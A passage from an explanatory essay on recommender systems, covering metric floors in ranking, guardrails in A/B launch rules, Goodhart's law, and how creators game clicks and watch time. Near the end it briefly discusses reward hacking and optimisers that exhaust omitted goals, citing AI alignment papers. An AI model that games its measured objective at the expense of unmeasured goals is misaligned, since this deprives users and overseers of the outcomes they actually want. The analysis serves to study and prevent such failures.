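| S₁ | −13.40% (−13.44% to −13.35%) | −2.25% (−2.32% to −2.18%) |
| S₂ | +0.39% (+0.34% to +0.44%) | +0.03% (−0.06% to +0.11%) |

For S₁, ACT removed about five-sixths of the drop. The remaining 2.25% drop is nearly three times the effect of a routine retraining, so if the floor was at the production level, the system did not meet it.

The paper describes the altered model for S₂ as one that lowers the metric, but the table shows a rise, with no explanation. The sign may be misplaced, or the metric may really have risen. A real rise is plausible because ACT would then have needed less weight to reach the floor, and the metric would have fallen back towards it. In either case, ACT brought the change close to zero. Chang and colleagues do not report how the corrections affected satisfaction, so any loss of satisfaction from keeping the floors is unknown.

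They also compared the offline estimate for S₁ with the live changes in 100 past A/B tests and found a correlation of 0.82, so the estimate accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between tests. That is enough to choose the direction and rough size of the correction, but not to rule out misses like the 2.25%.

### Other ways to adjust the weights

YouTube's earlier Learned Ranking Function changes the weights while the ranking model trains. It replaces the hand-built value model with a small neural network of roughly 10,000 parameters that turns predictions of users' behaviour into a score. Its stated goal is to maximise long-term satisfaction while keeping other metrics at or above set minimums.

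The score rests on a simple account of how people use a list. A user reads from the top and, at each video, clicks, leaves the page or moves on. Under this account, Wu and colleagues show that the best order for a single metric comes from sorting by:

P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

The lift is the extra future satisfaction from a click compared with leaving the page. A video with a 10% chance of a click, a 5% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 6 scores 4. Another with a 20% chance of a click, a 30% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 8 scores 3.2, so it ranks lower. Leaving also has some value, because the user may return through the homepage or search. When the team set that value to zero, satisfaction from the page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

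When there are several metrics, the network predicts a lift for each and adds the lifts up with weights. To keep the weights up to date, the system occasionally promotes a random video to the top of the list and records what happens. On these videos, the combined score must have at least a minimum correlation with each secondary metric. The system searches for the weights that meet this requirement while changing the score least. This criterion differs slightly from ACT's because it measures the size of each weighted term instead of the weight alone, so a metric's units don't affect the result. With one secondary metric, no search is necessary because the weight is either zero or the solution of a quadratic equation.

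The same architecture change that had moved the secondary metric by 13.15% moved it by 1.46% after this launched. However, the bound applies to a correlation rather than directly to the metric. An engineer cannot tell how many likes the platform will get from knowing that a score has a correlation of 0.1 with likes, and Wu and colleagues still tuned the constraint settings in live experiments.

On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, every video produces some watch time, but likes, shares and comments are rare. In a public dataset from such an app, users liked 1.61% of videos and commented on 0.24%. A model that learns from a weighted sum of these signals tends to learn mostly about watch time. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which choices bring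 the most reward over a whole session. The paper starts from the problem of maximising watch time while keeping the other metrics above minimum levels. Searching for the multipliers would take too long, because each set requires a new training run.

Their method trains in two stages. It first learns a separate policy for each secondary metric, where a policy is a rule that gives every video a probability of being shown. It then learns a policy for watch time that must stay close to those. With one secondary metric, the solution has a simple form:

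probability of a video ∝ its probability under the secondary policy × exp(advantage / λ)

A video's advantage is how much more watch time it would bring than the policy's average. Suppose the secondary policy shows video X 80% of the time and Y 20%, and that Y's advantage is 1 higher than X's. The final policy then shows X 78% of the time when λ is 10, 60% when λ is 1, and 35% when λ is 0.5.

For simplicity, Kuaishou uses the same λ for every secondary metric, and its method no longer includes the floors from the original problem. Keeping the policy close to others that did well on shares or comments makes a large fall in those metrics less likely but doesn't guarantee a minimum. A larger λ isn't always safer. In tests on recorded data, interactions fell both when λ was too small and when it was too large.

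In a live test, Cai and colleagues compared three systems with the platform's default model. The first learned from a weighted sum of the rewards, the second learned only from interactions, and the third used the two-stage method.

| System | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
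| Two-stage | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method beat the weighted sum on all four metrics. Cai and colleagues treat changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions as statistically significant, so the fall in comments may be noise. They attribute the fall to a natural trade-off with watch time. Another possible reason is that the live test counted shares, downloads and comments as a single signal, so a large enough gain in shares could offset a loss of comments.

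Newer recommenders create another problem by building a list one item at a time, with each choice altering the scores of the rest. A weight that suits the first song in a playlist may be wrong by the fifth. Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, describe a method from Spotify that updates the multiplier after every song. The system picks the song with the highest relevance + λ × contribution to the target, and then sets:

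λ = exp(−η × (contribution so far − contribution due so far))

If a ten-song playlist should include four songs from a chosen group, 0.4 are due per position. The multiplier starts at 1. With η at 0.5, it rises to 1.82 if the first three songs come from outside the group, and each song from the group then multiplies it by 0.74. A larger η makes the system correct faster but makes the playlist less relevant. The mathematics limits how far a playlist can miss the target but doesn't rule out a miss. The method works with an existing model and needs no retraining when the target changes.

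Spotify tested it on about a million users and 600,000 personalised playlists. Compared with a system that ranked for listening alone, the chosen group's share of streams rose by 5.44%, against 3.60% with fixed weights. Users skipped songs 0.16% more often, against 0.42% with fixed weights, and total minutes played did not fall. Moor and colleagues withhold the group's identity "for sensitivity reasons" and don't report whether the playlists met their target. The comparison between moving and fixed weights is still fair, because both versions used the same underlying model.

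### Guardrails in launch decisions

Companies also use the word "guardrail" for a condition that a change must meet in an A/B test before it launches. InfoQ (2021) reports that Airbnb introduced its guardrail system to stop one team from improving its own metrics at the expense of another's. The guarded metric is often engagement itself, and Facebook reportedly rejected some changes because they would have reduced it.

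A common rule lets a change through if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), says that most experimentation platforms use this rule for "neutral" launches, which are changes such as software migrations that aren't supposed to affect users. The rule favors imprecise experiments. A small test with an interval from −3% to +1% passes, even though the change may be lowering the metric by 3%, while a very large test with an interval from −0.09% to −0.01% fails because of a tiny loss.

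A non-inferiority test corrects this by setting a margin, the largest loss the company will accept. As Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) explains, a change passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above minus the margin. With a margin of 0.5%, the small test now fails and the large one passes. A team must now show that any harm is small, instead of merely failing to find harm.

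Stitch Fix sets the margin using a rule from clinical trials: choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice. mverbakel (2021), in *Non-inferiority testing*, advises basing it on what the change costs or is worth, and expressing it as a percentage because the baseline may differ from what was expected. But halving the margin quadruples the number of users a test needs, which favors a larger margin. Alcain and colleagues say that practitioners often give up on non-inferiority tests for this reason and go back to testing for a difference from zero.

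Spotify has published its complete launch rule. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, illustrate it with a change meant to increase music listening, with podcast listening as a guardrail. Spotify recommends a launch only if:

- at least one success metric, such as minutes of music, has significantly improved;
- every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test;
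- no metric has significantly deteriorated;
- checks on the experiment itself, such as whether the groups are the right size, have found no fault.

Because every guardrail must pass, each one adds another opportunity for a harmless change to fail. The power of a test is the probability that it detects what it is meant to detect, and companies often aim for 80%. For a guardrail, this means that a change with no effect passes 80% of the time. If there are five guardrails and their results are independent, the probability that it passes all five is:

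0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328

The company would therefore reject a harmless change about two times out of three. With ten guardrails, the chance of passing falls to 11%. In practice, metrics often move together, which raises the chance of passing, but it reaches 80% only if all the tests succeed and fail together.

Spotify's remedy is to give each test more power. If the company wants an 80% chance of passing all G guardrails, it can accept a 20% / G chance of failure on each, so with five guardrails each test needs 96% power. This works even if the metrics are correlated. When the launch also needs a success metric, the divisor becomes G + 1. At the usual 5% significance level, going from 80% to 96% power takes almost 1.9 times as many users. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the significance level needs no correction for guardrails, because a harmful change gets no extra chances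 when it has to pass every test. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* describes how the company builds the rule into its experimentation platform, which automatically gives teams a recommendation.

Other companies make guardrails less absolute. Airbnb's system escalates a change when a metric falls past a threshold, and has separate checks for statistical power and for significant declines. *AgentX* (2026), which describes software agents that run experiments on industrial recommenders, gives each part of the business its own thresholds. It automatically blocks only changes that cause severe declines, and sends those that cause moderate declines to a person for review. It also combines several metrics at an exchange rate, so a small loss on one can't block a change that brings a large gain on another. This avoids many false rejections, but it turns a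 floor back into a weight, so somebody must again decide how much each metric is worth.

Alcain and colleagues propose replacing the pass-or-fail test for neutral launches with an expected loss, which is the probability that the change is harmful multiplied by the average harm if it is. If the estimated effect is m and its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is s, then:

expected loss = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

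where φ and Φ are the height of the normal curve and the area to its left. For an estimate of exactly zero, this comes to about 0.4 × s. Alcain and colleagues suggest a review from 0.3% and a block above 1%. A change with an estimated effect of zero would then launch if the standard error were 0.5%, go to review at 1%, and be blocked at 3%. All three would pass a check for zero.

They chose the 1% threshold to match expert committees' decisions on 17 past experiments at Meta. The committees had launched 14 and blocked three. When they set the threshold with each experiment left out in turn, it matched all 14 launches but only two of the three blocks. With only three blocked experiments, this is weak evidence that the threshold would stop harmful changes in general.

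### Small losses that add up

Each launch test compares a change with the current system, which already includes the losses from previous launches. A loss that is acceptable once can therefore recur many times. If 20 launches each reduce a metric by a permitted 0.2%, its final level is:

0.998²⁰ = 0.961

The metric has fallen by 3.9%, although every launch followed the rules and nobody decided to accept a fall that large. mverbakel calls these "cascading losses" and notes that they are a particular concern when a margin is used.

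Ordinary tests catch only some of these losses. In a test with a margin of 0.5%, a significance level of 5% and enough users for 80% power, a change that truly lowers the metric by 0.2% passes about 44% of the time. Spotify's condition that no metric may significantly deteriorate helps with that metric only in larger tests, because at this sample size any measured decline small enough to pass is too small to be significant.

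Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a harmful variant passes. If a team tests three variants in separate experiments and each truly lowers the metric by 0.2%, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. Alcain and colleagues call this the "'Safe' Winner's Curse" and warn that it leads to "cumulative metric erosion". They suggest adjusting each estimate towards the typical result of past launches, so that a lucky result counts for less, but leave this to future work. Their expected-loss rule would not stop the erosion on its own, because a precisely measured loss of 0.2% has an expected loss of 0.2%, which is below the level for review.

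*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) names three remedies: comparing every release with a fixed reference, keeping a budget for the total loss, or setting a target for the whole series of releases. Its experiments cover only single upgrades. With a yearly budget of 1%, five launches that each lowered the metric by 0.2% would use it up, and the next would have to cause no loss or recover some of it. A budget works only if the recorded losses are accurate, and retries make the recorded losses smaller than the real ones.

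A fixed reference avoids that problem, but it can't be last year's number, since metrics also change with the seasons and the mix of users. So the company has to keep some people on the old system, as platforms already do in the holdouts for team goals. The protection lasts only as long as the holdout, so if the team starts a new one from the current system every half-year, the reference falls along with the metric.

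ACT offers a different, partial protection because it applies the same floor to every version of the ranking. If a launch lowers a metric already at its floor by 0.2%, the next recalculation increases the metric's weight and the metric recovers, as long as engineers don't change the floor. The harm from the 20 launches then appears mainly as lower satisfaction, the primary metric.

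## Why a bound can be met while its purpose is missed

The operators of the two-article site set a floor of 0.09 clicks per showing because they took a click as a sign that a reader had found something worthwhile. They want satisfying clicks, the ones readers are glad of afterwards, but they cannot count these. Suppose article A gets 0.09 satisfying clicks per showing and article B gets 0.05. Each article then gets 0.01 unsatisfying clicks per showing, so clicks are an excellent proxy, and every extra click that the floor requires is a satisfying one.

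A publisher now adds article C, whose headline promises far more than the article delivers. (This C replaces the one used earlier to show why randomising matters.) It averages 0.14 clicks and 0.45 minutes of reading per showing, but only 0.02 satisfying clicks. The site can now reach its floor by mixing C with B, which loses much less reading time than mixing A with B. If C's share is c, the site gets 0.06 + 0.08c clicks per showing, which reaches the floor of 0.09 when c is 0.375.

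| Ranking | A | B | C | Clicks | Minutes | Satisfying clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C, floor of 0.09 clicks | 75% | 25% | – | 0.09 | 0.275 | 0.080 |
| With C, same floor | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.09 | 0.481 | 0.039 |
| With C, no floor | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| With C, clicks maximised | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.020 |

An A/B test of the new plan against the old one would show reading time up by 75% and clicks unchanged. The new plan would easily pass Spotify's launch rule, even though satisfying clicks have fallen by half. The site would now get more of these clicks with no floor.

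The Lagrange multiplier is misleading too. Replacing one showing of B with C gains 0.08 clicks and loses 0.05 minutes, so the multiplier falls from 7.5 minutes per extra click to 0.625. The operators might conclude that the floor has become easier to keep, and raise it. At a floor of 0.12, C would take 75% of showings and satisfying clicks would drop to 0.0275. If the site could set a floor of 0.08 directly on satisfying clicks, it would return to showing A three times out of four, and one more satisfying click would still mean losing 7.5 minutes.

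### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a metric can diverge from the goal behind it. In its basic set-up, a "regulator" cannot observe the goal, so it sets a floor on the metric and allows every state of the world that meets it.

In the regressional form, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric selects for both. Suppose satisfaction and idle curiosity contribute equally to the differences in clicks between articles. An article with 0.02 more clicks than average then has only about 0.01 more satisfying clicks. A floor on clicks still helps, though by less than the increase in clicks, and operators can allow for the difference when they set the floor. For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats this form as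 the easiest to deal with.

The extremal form appears when selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen under a floor even if the metric never takes an extreme value, because a floor restricts only the metric. Among all the rankings that meet the floor, the site picks the one with the most reading time, and that ranking may be very unusual in other ways. In the example, clicks stay at 0.09, but they come from a mixture of articles the site has never shown before.

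The causal form comes from the regulator's intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' test scores, which raises the metric without improving what the students know. A platform could similarly meet a floor on likes by making the like button bigger. LinkedIn's impression floor for widget W4 failed in a related way, apparently because it changed who saw the widget and so weakened the link between impressions and clicks.

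In the adversarial form, somebody else responds to the metric for their own ends. In the standard example, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In a ranking with a floor, the multiplier rewards clicks as the bounty rewarded dead cobras. At the original multiplier of 7.5 minutes per click, A and B both score 0.95, so an article that nobody reads would outrank them if it drew 0.13 clicks per showing. When the floor is slack, the multiplier is zero and clicks add nothing to an article's score. The reward for gaming is therefore greatest where the platform finds its floor hardest to meet.

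These forms often occur together. Article C is an extremal failure, and if the publisher wrote it with the click floor in mind, it is also an adversarial one.

### When a bound is safer than a target

Once a platform meets a floor on clicks, it has no reason to seek more, as it would if it were maximising them. In the table, maximising clicks leaves 0.02 satisfying clicks per showing, about half as many as the floor does. But the floor also lets the platform use any surplus elsewhere. Each showing of C brings more clicks than the floor requires, so the platform shows B more often and stops showing article A, which had met the floor and satisfied readers.

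The benefit of stopping early depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and the goal and the metric are negatively correlated among the top scores. A moderate minimum for every item doesn't force a platform to seek those top scores. A minimum average gives less protection, because a few items with enormous scores can make up for low scores elsewhere.

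*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimizing a proxy stops serving the true goal, since this would require a mathematical expression of that goal. The paper is about general-purpose AI, and its claim seems too strong for a recommender. A platform can survey a sample of users to check whether posts with more clicks still satisfy people. It would have to keep checking, because one new post can change where that point lies.

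*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also gives some formal support for restraint. It shows that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective produces catastrophic outcomes, while one with capabilities limited by the right amount produces valuable ones. However, a floor in a recommender constrains only the secondary metric. The platform still maximises the primary metric as hard as it can, and that metric is usually a proxy too.

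A bound is therefore safest when it requires no more than the platform has already reached without harm, when nobody can produce the metric with little effort, and when sacrificing the goal would not improve the primary metric. The last condition can be stated precisely with some statistics.

### Why a positive correlation is not enough

Suppose that every item has a primary metric u, a secondary metric s and a contribution g to the purpose that the secondary metric stands for. Scale each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that together they follow a normal distribution. If ρ stands for the correlation between two of them, the best estimate of g from the other two is:

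E[g | u, s] = [(ρ_gu − ρ_us ρ_gs) × u + (ρ_gs − ρ_us ρ_gu) × s] / (1 − ρ_us²)

If the coefficient on s is positive, then among items with the same u, those with more s tend to serve the purpose better, and a floor on s raises g when it just begins to bind. If the coefficient is negative, the floor lowers g at that point.

The coefficient can be negative even when s and g are positively correlated. Let u be watch time, s clicks and g satisfaction. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between clicks and satisfaction, 0.6 between watch time and satisfaction, and 0.7 between watch time and clicks. The term that determines the coefficient's sign is then 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.12. People are more satisfied with videos that get more clicks, but only because those videos also get more watch time. If the platform shows the top 10% of videos by watch time alone, their average satisfaction is 1.05 standard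 deviations above the mean. If a click floor forces the platform to weight clicks and watch time equally, the average falls to 0.86.

Even with a positive coefficient, a platform can set the floor too high. If both coefficients are positive, g is highest when the multiplier equals the second coefficient divided by the first. Beyond that point, a stricter floor reduces g.

The same calculation can explain why Facebook's users became less active in the long run when its ranking lacked quality terms. Engagement and quality can each correlate positively with retention but negatively with each other. Ranking by engagement then retains more users than ranking by date, and adding quality terms retains even more. With these correlations, a floor on engagement can also lower the average quality of what people see.

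In this argument, the stock of items and the number of showings are fixed, and the distribution is normal, which excludes the thick tails that make Goodhart's law strong. Nobody observes g for every item, so the platform has to estimate the correlations from surveys or experiments, and the estimates may be out of date by the time it sets the floor. Publishers can also change the correlations.

### Publishers who can exaggerate

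A small model shows how they might do so. Each headline has some appeal, s. A reader who clicks gets something worth s if the publisher is honest and nothing if the publisher is dishonest. Honest publishers can use only true headlines, while dishonest ones can write anything. Readers know how common lies are at each level of appeal but can't spot individual liars, and they click more often when they expect to get more.

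Dishonest publishers pile into the most appealing headlines until readers' distrust makes those headlines no more clickable than slightly duller ones. In equilibrium, every headline above some level κ (kappa) has the same expected value to the reader, which is κ. It follows that:

share of headlines that are true = κ / s, for s above κ

Below κ, every headline is true. Suppose there are 100 honest headlines at each of three levels of appeal (2, 4 and 8) and 100 dishonest headlines in total. The dishonest publishers all choose level 8, so half the headlines readers see there are false. A click at level 8 is therefore worth 4 on average, the same as at level 4, so no dishonest publisher gains by moving to another level.

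The headlines at level 2 are all true and get the fewest clicks. A floor on clicks therefore moves showings to the upper two levels, where a third of the headlines are false. Readers still get more from an average click there (4 instead of 2). So the floor works if it is meant to give readers more of what they enjoy, but it makes the feed less accurate.

The result depends on readers being unable to tell publishers apart. If they could recognise names and remember who had misled them, a liar would lose future clicks. The model also omits any penalty for lying and any effort that publishers put into better work.

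Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, include that effort and reach a rather different conclusion. In their model, creators compete for recommendations by choosing how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks, and they skip content that is worse than their alternatives. A creator who wants to use more tricks must therefore offer more quality to compensate. In equilibrium, the highest-quality content tends to contain the most tricks, and Immorlica and colleagues find the same positive correlation in a Twitter dataset.

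The two models give different results because users in the second can see the tricks before they decide. This seems to describe a long video padded with cliffhangers well but a false headline poorly. Even in the second model, a floor on quality could be met by excellent work so full of tricks that users get almost nothing out of it. Immorlica and colleagues also prove that, once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations and can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Their model assumes an unusually well-informed platform that never recommends anything a user would rather skip.

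### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, provide a way to test the seemingly obvious remedy of adding more floors. They consider an optimiser whose objective omits some of the things people care about. One of their examples is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely difficult to measure.

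Suppose the feed starts with scores of 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Optimisation first raises the total to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the objective can still rise, and optimisation continues until revenue and engagement quality are both at 7.07 and the other two are at 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

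Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimiser could trade away a little more of it to improve the objective. Second, if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the true value eventually drops below any given level. The proofs assume that more of each attribute is always better but uses up resources, and that the optimiser does not stop early. The second result also requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

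A floor of 5 on diversity would be well worth having, since it would raise the feed's final value from 14.1 to 17.2, but well-being would still end at 0. The second theorem holds as long as one attribute that matters has no floor, whatever the lower limits on the others. These floors are also on the attributes themselves, while a platform can usually bound only a proxy for each.

The paper offers two solutions. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its present level, which amounts to a bound on each and is hard to do when the set is large and unknown. The other is to revise the objective regularly, each time choosing the attributes that people currently care about most. This works if the optimiser wastes nothing and makes changes slowly relative to how often the objective is revised. Platforms do revise their metrics, as YouTube did in 2012, so the theorem, which assumes a fixed objective,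 describes a platform between revisions better than one over a decade.

The claim of unlimited harm is the least convincing part when applied to a recommender. In the feed example, no attribute goes below 0, and the worst possible total is 14.1. Many real attributes have a similar natural limit, and users who dislike the feed can leave. The first theorem, that any attribute the platform leaves out will be used up, is more relevant because it doesn't depend on harm being unlimited.

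### Users who stay longer than they want to

Users' freedom to leave only partly protects them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, split each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2", and treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. System 2 decides whether to visit. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. System 1 wants one more item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. While system 1 wants another item, the user can't leave. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

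The user's expected net benefit from a session, and its expected length in items, are:

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted and the second covers the items after that. Here are the results for v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5:

| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
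| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length by making its content more moreish will stop at a moreishness of 0.8, where the user gains nothing from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length in this way always leaves the user with no gain when only moreishness varies, and also when more moreish content is somewhat more valuable.

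With a floor, the platform could stop much earlier, but the floor doesn't determine how the platform meets it. Suppose sessions must average at least three items. Raising p to 0.5 achieves this but cuts the user's benefit from 4 to 3. Raising q to two-thirds, by offering more of what system 2 wants, also achieves it and raises the benefit to 6. The platform sees three items per session in both cases. Adding a floor on the number of visitors would not distinguish the two cases, because in this example everyone keeps coming until p passes 0.8. If users differ in what else they could be doing, those with the best alternatives leave first, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for longer sessions combined with fewer visitors.

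They also show when engagement is a good proxy. If no content has a moreishness above α and all of it has a value within β of some v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most:

2β × (length of the session that is best for the user) + α(v₀ + β) / (1 − α)

With α at 0.05, β at 0.1, v₀ at 3 and a best session of two items, the loss is at most 0.56, compared with a benefit of about 4. A platform for short language lessons might satisfy these conditions. If it doesn't, the theorem gives two possible reasons. The most engaging content may be more moreish, or it may be less valuable per item and take longer to satisfy the user, like a series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

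The model assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will do for them, that items do not depend on one another, and that users don't change. These assumptions guarantee that nobody keeps visiting at a loss. A person with a strong habit might keep doing so, so the zero in the table may be optimistic. System 2 may also not always be right, since someone may plan to watch lectures and be happy afterwards to have watched football.

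### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists have studied the same problem in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. If effort spent teaching basic skills leaves less for the rest, a bonus for test scores leads teachers to put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

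When the scores contain no random error, their formula for the best bonus reduces to:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the effort lost on the unmeasured task for each unit gained on the measured one. If B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8, the best bonus is 6 when d is 0.5 and only 2 when d is 1. Random error in the scores reduces the best bonus further. If the two tasks help each other, d is negative and the best bonus is above 10.

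The multiplier on a click floor acts like the bonus, because it sets how much exposure a publisher gains from each extra click. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise lowering this rate when pursuing clicks damages other work. A floor doesn't allow that, because its multiplier rises until the floor is met, whatever publishers neglect. On this argument, a small fixed weight is safer than a floor when publishers can easily shift effort from other work to clicks.

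Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in an extreme case, the best bonus for finishing on schedule is zero. In this case, a builder's unmeasured care is essential to the job, and the builder can freely move time between working carefully and finishing on schedule. They also point out that employers who can't measure performance often restrict employees' other activities, and that these restrictions can replace incentives. For a platform, this would mean banning a particular tactic, such as headlines that withhold the main fact, instead of setting a minimum number of clicks.

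The flat wage works because the model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as their employer asks. That is plausible for teachers and for the many people who post for pleasure, but less plausible for a company that earns its money from advertising. A school can also pay all its teachers the same, whereas a feed has to rank something first, so it always rewards somebody. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems. The assumption of willing work is even harder to defend for a ranking model trained only on measured outcomes, because nothing in its training encourages work that the metrics omit.

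## How creators, publishers and users game the metrics

Creators rarely know a platform's exact weights, but they can see which posts spread and make more like them. If predicted clicks, comments or watch time raise an item's score, people have a reason to generate them with as little effort as possible. Where exposure also brings in advertising revenue or payments from the platform, people do this as a business.

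### Clicks, comments and watch time

Clickbait headlines leave out the one fact a reader wants to know, or promise more than the article contains. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (2021) describes a Facebook programme that let publishers earn advertising revenue from their articles. Facebook at first did little to check who joined, and clickbait farms in Myanmar could make thousands of dollars a month from it, about ten times the average salary. Posting the same article on several pages could draw clicks from up to twice as many people, so farms ran networks of pages.

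Facebook uses classifiers to detect headlines that withhold or exaggerate information, and lowers the scores of those posts. In Facebook's two-year holdout, users whose feeds were ranked without these demotions and other quality terms ended up less active than other users, so demoting low-quality posts seems to have kept people on the platform. The holdout could not show whether publishers also wrote less clickbait.

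Posts that ask people to comment or tag a friend, known as engagement bait, exploit the weight that ranking gives to predicted comments. Facebook began demoting them in 2017. When it published its first list of widely viewed posts in 2021, the top individual posts were still text memes with easy questions, such as which foods people dislike. The most viewed was a year-old image that challenged people to find three words in a jumble of letters. Engadget reports that the posts had more than 80 million views. Comments on such posts are weak evidence of the "meaningful social interactions" that Facebook wanted to promote, although the posts are harmless and many people presumably enjoy answering.

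A platform can also stop rewarding the signal. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they also rank political and health posts differently from other posts. Ignoring predicted comments removes the reward for provoking them, but it also discards any useful information from sincere ones.

Creators can raise watch time by padding their videos. YouTube allows mid-video ads in videos at least eight minutes long (ten until 2020), so a creator with six minutes of material has a reason to add two more. Facebook has strengthened a similar incentive. In March 2026 it said its payments to creators would put more emphasis on longer watch time (Cinque, 2026, *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*).

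A platform cannot use watch time alone to tell a padded video from a longer one that people value. It could cap the number of minutes that count, but that would also penalise good long videos. Surveys are a better check and are harder to game because the platform chooses whom to ask.

### Copied posts and troll farms

A post that did well once will probably do well again, and ranking models learn from past engagement. Copying successful posts is therefore an easy way to get high predicted engagement, even for someone who knows nothing about the audience.

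In 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, examined who ran the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Cunningham and colleagues report that a substantial share had administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, whose main tactic was reposting material with high engagement rates. In his internal report, Allen called these operations troll farms, a term for organised groups that post provocative or false content.

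According to Sydney Business Insights, the pages reached 140 million American users a month, 75% of whom had never followed any of them. The farms thus owed most of their reach to Facebook's distribution rather than to followers. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reports that their pages, if combined, would have formed the largest page on Facebook by 40%.

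Another internal analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems if the analysis covered only posts that users saw. A ranking that penalises low quality hides low-quality posts with low predicted engagement, so the low-quality posts that remain will have unusually high predicted engagement, even if quality and engagement are unrelated among all posts.

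Allen later co-founded the Integrity Institute, a think tank on platform safety, and continued this work with public data. Each quarter Facebook publishes the 20 posts and 20 links that the most American users saw. Allen (2022), in *The Integrity Institute’s Analysis of Facebook’s Widely Viewed Content Report*, put each of them through four checks:

- Can a typical user find the name of a person responsible for it?
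- Does the account mainly post its own material? An item fails if the Institute can find earlier copies.
- Does it spread without a network of pages or groups that post nearly identical material?
- Does it comply with Facebook's rules?

An item that fails any check fails overall. Cunningham and colleagues report a failure rate of 60% to 80% over 2021 and 2022, while Allen reports that it rose from 65% to 85% during 2021. With 40 items per quarter, each item accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the quarterly rate.

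Much of the rise came from Facebook's own decisions. Earlier in the year it was boosting posts from health organisations such as UNICEF, which pass easily. By the last quarter it seemed to have replaced them with Instagram Reels, short videos that often came from anonymous accounts, and such accounts' share of the list rose from 5% to 45%. The finding on copying is more reliable, because most items were unoriginal in every quarter. Platformer's *All the most popular posts on Facebook are plagiarized* had reported the same pattern in the first list.

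These lists contain only the most successful items, so they cannot show what share of everything people see would fail a check. An item can also fail a check without harming anyone, such as a good joke reposted by an anonymous page. The lists do show that copied content could reach the largest audiences on Facebook.

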